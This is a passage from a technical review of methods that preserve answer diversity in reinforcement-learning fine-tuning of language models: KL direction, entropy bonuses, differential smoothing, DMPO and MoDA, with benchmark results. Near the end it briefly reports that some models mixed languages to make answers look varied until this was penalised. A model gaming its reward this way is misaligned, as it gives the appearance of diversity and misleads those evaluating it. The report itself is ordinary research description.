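Wang, Shen and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the reward that each next step will lead to. All valid steps end up with the same predicted value, so the model doesn't learn to favor one over the others. Q-learning kept more variety at a given accuracy than ordinary policy updates did. But it needed a reward for each step, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when only the finished path was rewarded.

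### Replacing reverse KL with forward KL

*The Choice of Divergence* uses forward KL as a form of rehearsal, because forward KL penalises a policy for dropping the reference model's common answers. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set, along with correct answers from the original model. Training on this set minimises the forward KL, which amounts to imitating the stored answers. On all other problems, the model learns from the reward alone, with no KL penalty.

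The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries on the Bird dataset and also tested it on a second dataset, Spider. Another version used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
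| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

On Bird, the direction of the penalty made almost no difference. Forward KL did better on Spider, and by a wider margin when the researchers tested these query-trained models on maths problems. Average pass@k over six maths test sets was 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, compared with 60.4% before training. Forward KL seems to have preserved skills that the training didn't cover. On Bird and Spider, none of the trained models in the table matched the original model's pass@16.

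This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty's direction, because the forward-KL runs also trained on stored correct answers. Imitating good answers could preserve skills regardless of the penalty's direction. The researchers did tune the reverse-KL baseline, though. They tried several coefficients, and those above 0.02 made the model learn less than it did with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

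Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) report less consistent results in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*. They argue that reverse KL prevents a policy from finding answers to which the reference model gives zero probability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so reverse KL rarely rules out an answer completely, but an extremely unlikely answer can be just as hard to find. The table shows pass@1,024 for Qwen2.5 models on two years of AIME problems.

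| Method | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Forward KL, adjusted reference | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The last method flattens the reference model's probabilities where rewards are low, so the policy explores more. Each version of forward KL beat reverse KL in three of the four columns and lost in the fourth. Each year's test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points. The forward-KL objective also includes an entropy bonus, which could account for some of the gains.

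The two studies estimate forward KL differently, which may matter. *The Choice of Divergence* uses answers from the original model. Deng and colleagues use answers from the current policy, so an answer the policy has stopped giving rarely enters their estimate.

### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

An ordinary KL penalty has one coefficient with two jobs. As *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out, β sets both the pull towards the reference model and how sharply the policy favours better-scoring answers. The paper proposes an objective, Soft Preference Learning, that controls these separately. Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty has a similar effect. With a bonus of strength η, the optimum that Deng and colleagues derive is

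π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/(β + η)) × exp(r(x, y) / (β + η))

When η equals β, the reference probabilities are raised to the power one half, so two equally good answers with reference odds of 4 to 1 end up at 2 to 1. A KL penalty alone can't increase the rarer answer's relative probability.

The same formula also makes garbled responses more likely relative to good ones. A garbled response that was 10,000 times less likely than a good one becomes only 100 times less likely before accounting for the reward, and garbled responses vastly outnumber good ones.

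Whether the bonus helps overall depends on how many right answers a problem has. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, compared its effect on four tasks:

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 from an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Maths | 3.7 | −6.0% |
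| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would explain why some papers recommend raising entropy and others lowering it. An entropy bonus can also be too weak to matter. The *RAGEN* agents that fell into repetitive reasoning were trained with an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.001.

Looser clipping can also help rare tokens. PPO and GRPO usually stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since the token was sampled. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore reach only about 1.2% in one round, while a token at 85% can rise almost to certainty. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%. *RAGEN* found that looser clipping made agent training more stable and more successful. In *The Choice of Divergence*, however, a Llama model's maths training crashed with the 28% limit, and the researchers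 went back to 20%.

### Bonuses only for correct answers

Gai and colleagues designed a bonus that treats right and wrong answers differently. Their method, differential smoothing, changes the GRPO advantage A as follows:

- for a correct response: A − γ₁ × log π(y | x)
- for a wrong response: A + γ₂ × log π(y | x)

Suppose two correct responses have log probabilities of −20 and −40 and an advantage of +1. With γ₁ = 0.03, their advantages become 1.6 and 2.2, so training reinforces the rarer one more. With γ₂ = 0.01, two wrong responses with the same log probabilities and an advantage of −1 end up with advantages of −1.2 and −1.4. Training then penalizes the rarer mistake more, which concentrates the errors.

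In a simpler version that uses the reference model's probabilities and a KL penalty, the bonus changes the exponent on the probabilities of correct answers from 1 to 1 − γ₁/β. If γ₁ is half of β, two correct answers with odds of 4 to 1 end up at 2 to 1, and if γ₁ equals β, they end up equally likely. Unlike an entropy bonus, this bonus leaves the relative odds of wrong answers unchanged. Typicality bias in human ratings has the opposite effect on correct answers, raising the exponent above 1.

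Across several models and five maths benchmarks, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. On Countdown, it raised pass@k by about 4% at every k. The researchers also compared both methods with the original model over a very large number of attempts:

| Attempts | GRPO minus original model | Differential smoothing minus original model |
|---|---|---|
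| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

The original model overtook GRPO between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts but never overtook differential smoothing. GRPO was slightly ahead of differential smoothing at 64 attempts, so smoothing did not help at every number of attempts.

The bonus may also affect response length. A long response has a lower log probability than a short one because it contains more tokens. Unless the code corrects for this, the formula gives long answers larger rewards when they are correct and larger penalties when they are wrong.

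Most RLHF tasks have no checker for correct answers, so other methods increase diversity directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a curiosity reward to PPO. Output diversity rose by 16.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but by only 6.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy among policies that meet a quality requirement, and reports more diversity than RLHF at competitive quality.

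### Matching a target distribution

Some methods tell the policy how to divide its probability among answers. Inverse probability scaling does this by making probabilities proportional to rewards. DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, works within each group of sampled responses:

1. It gives each response a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward.
2. It calculates the policy's current shares from the average log probability per token, so that long responses aren't at a disadvantage.
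3. It adds the average squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

For example, three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 have target shares of 44%, 40% and 16% when α = 1. If the policy's shares are 44%, 24% and 32%, the added term mainly moves probability from the third response to the second. Training only for the highest reward would neglect the second response, although it is nearly as good as the first.

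One test of DMPO used hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each valid solution against one from a standard solver. On text puzzles, DMPO averaged 43.9% of the solver's quality and GRPO 40.1%. DMPO also produced slightly more valid solutions (85.3% against 83.4%). On six maths benchmarks, it averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

None of these scores measures variety directly. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the researchers interpret as confident, structured reasoning. The results are good evidence that the method finds better solutions, but weaker evidence that it keeps a wider range of them. The target also covers only the responses in the current group, so it can't protect an answer that the policy has stopped producing.

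### Training separate modes

A model can also learn to produce different answers on request. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a method called MoDA adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six roles. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how to make them differ.

Each answer earns a reward for quality. It also earns a diversity reward if its quality passes a threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt from five answers by the original model. The diversity reward is

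(1 − similarity to the most similar other answer) / 2

The method compares each answer with the one most similar to it, rather than using average similarity, so that one unusual answer cannot earn a reward for five near-copies. It also penalises excessive length, switching to another language and faulty formatting.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. The table shows its results on three sets of open-ended tasks, which it answered without written reasoning. The quality scores are comparable only within a row.

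| Task | Variety in meaning, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General open-ended prompts (NoveltyBench) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Ideas for future papers (PreScience) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

Variety and quality both rose on the first task. On the second, variety rose a lot and quality fell slightly. On the third, variety barely rose and quality fell by some amount. When the model reasoned before answering, variety on NoveltyBench rose much further, from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

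When the prompt omits the role line, the model gives a single ordinary answer. Average accuracy in this mode rose from 62.9% to 73.2% on seven general tests without written reasoning, and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. Some of the gain without reasoning may come from better answer formatting, since a GLM model trained the same way rose from 21.8% to 84.9% on school maths, more than one would expect from learning new maths.

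### What the extra variety costs

Several of these methods need extra sampling. *The Choice of Divergence* needs eight attempts at every problem before training, but it doesn't have to run a reference model during training. MoDA needs five scored answers per prompt in advance, and a user has to run the model in several roles to benefit from the variety. Differential smoothing and DMPO add little computation because they reuse the responses that GRPO already samples.

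Protecting too much of the original model lowers the accuracy of single answers. When *The Choice of Divergence* applied its Jensen-Shannon penalty to every problem, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's 75.0%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's 58.5%. Restricting the penalty to problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight, which made up 8% of the data, gave a pass@16 of 73.5% and a single-answer accuracy of 61.4%.

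Training directly on pass@k can involve a similar trade-off. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, one such method slightly raised pass@64 on maths but lowered pass@1, and its training collapsed on Countdown. *Beyond Mode Collapse* tested two others on puzzles with images. One found valid solutions more often than GRPO (62.7% against 55.7%), but its average quality score was lower (34.8% against 38.4%).

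A diversity reward can also make answers more varied but worse. With only the diversity reward, MoDA's model scored highest on variety, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in the different roles. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together without a threshold worked only for a narrow range of diversity weights. A low weight had little effect, while weights of 10 and 100 made answers varied but much less accurate. Even with a threshold, some models mixed languages, which made their answers look different, and quality dropped until the researchers penalised the mixing.
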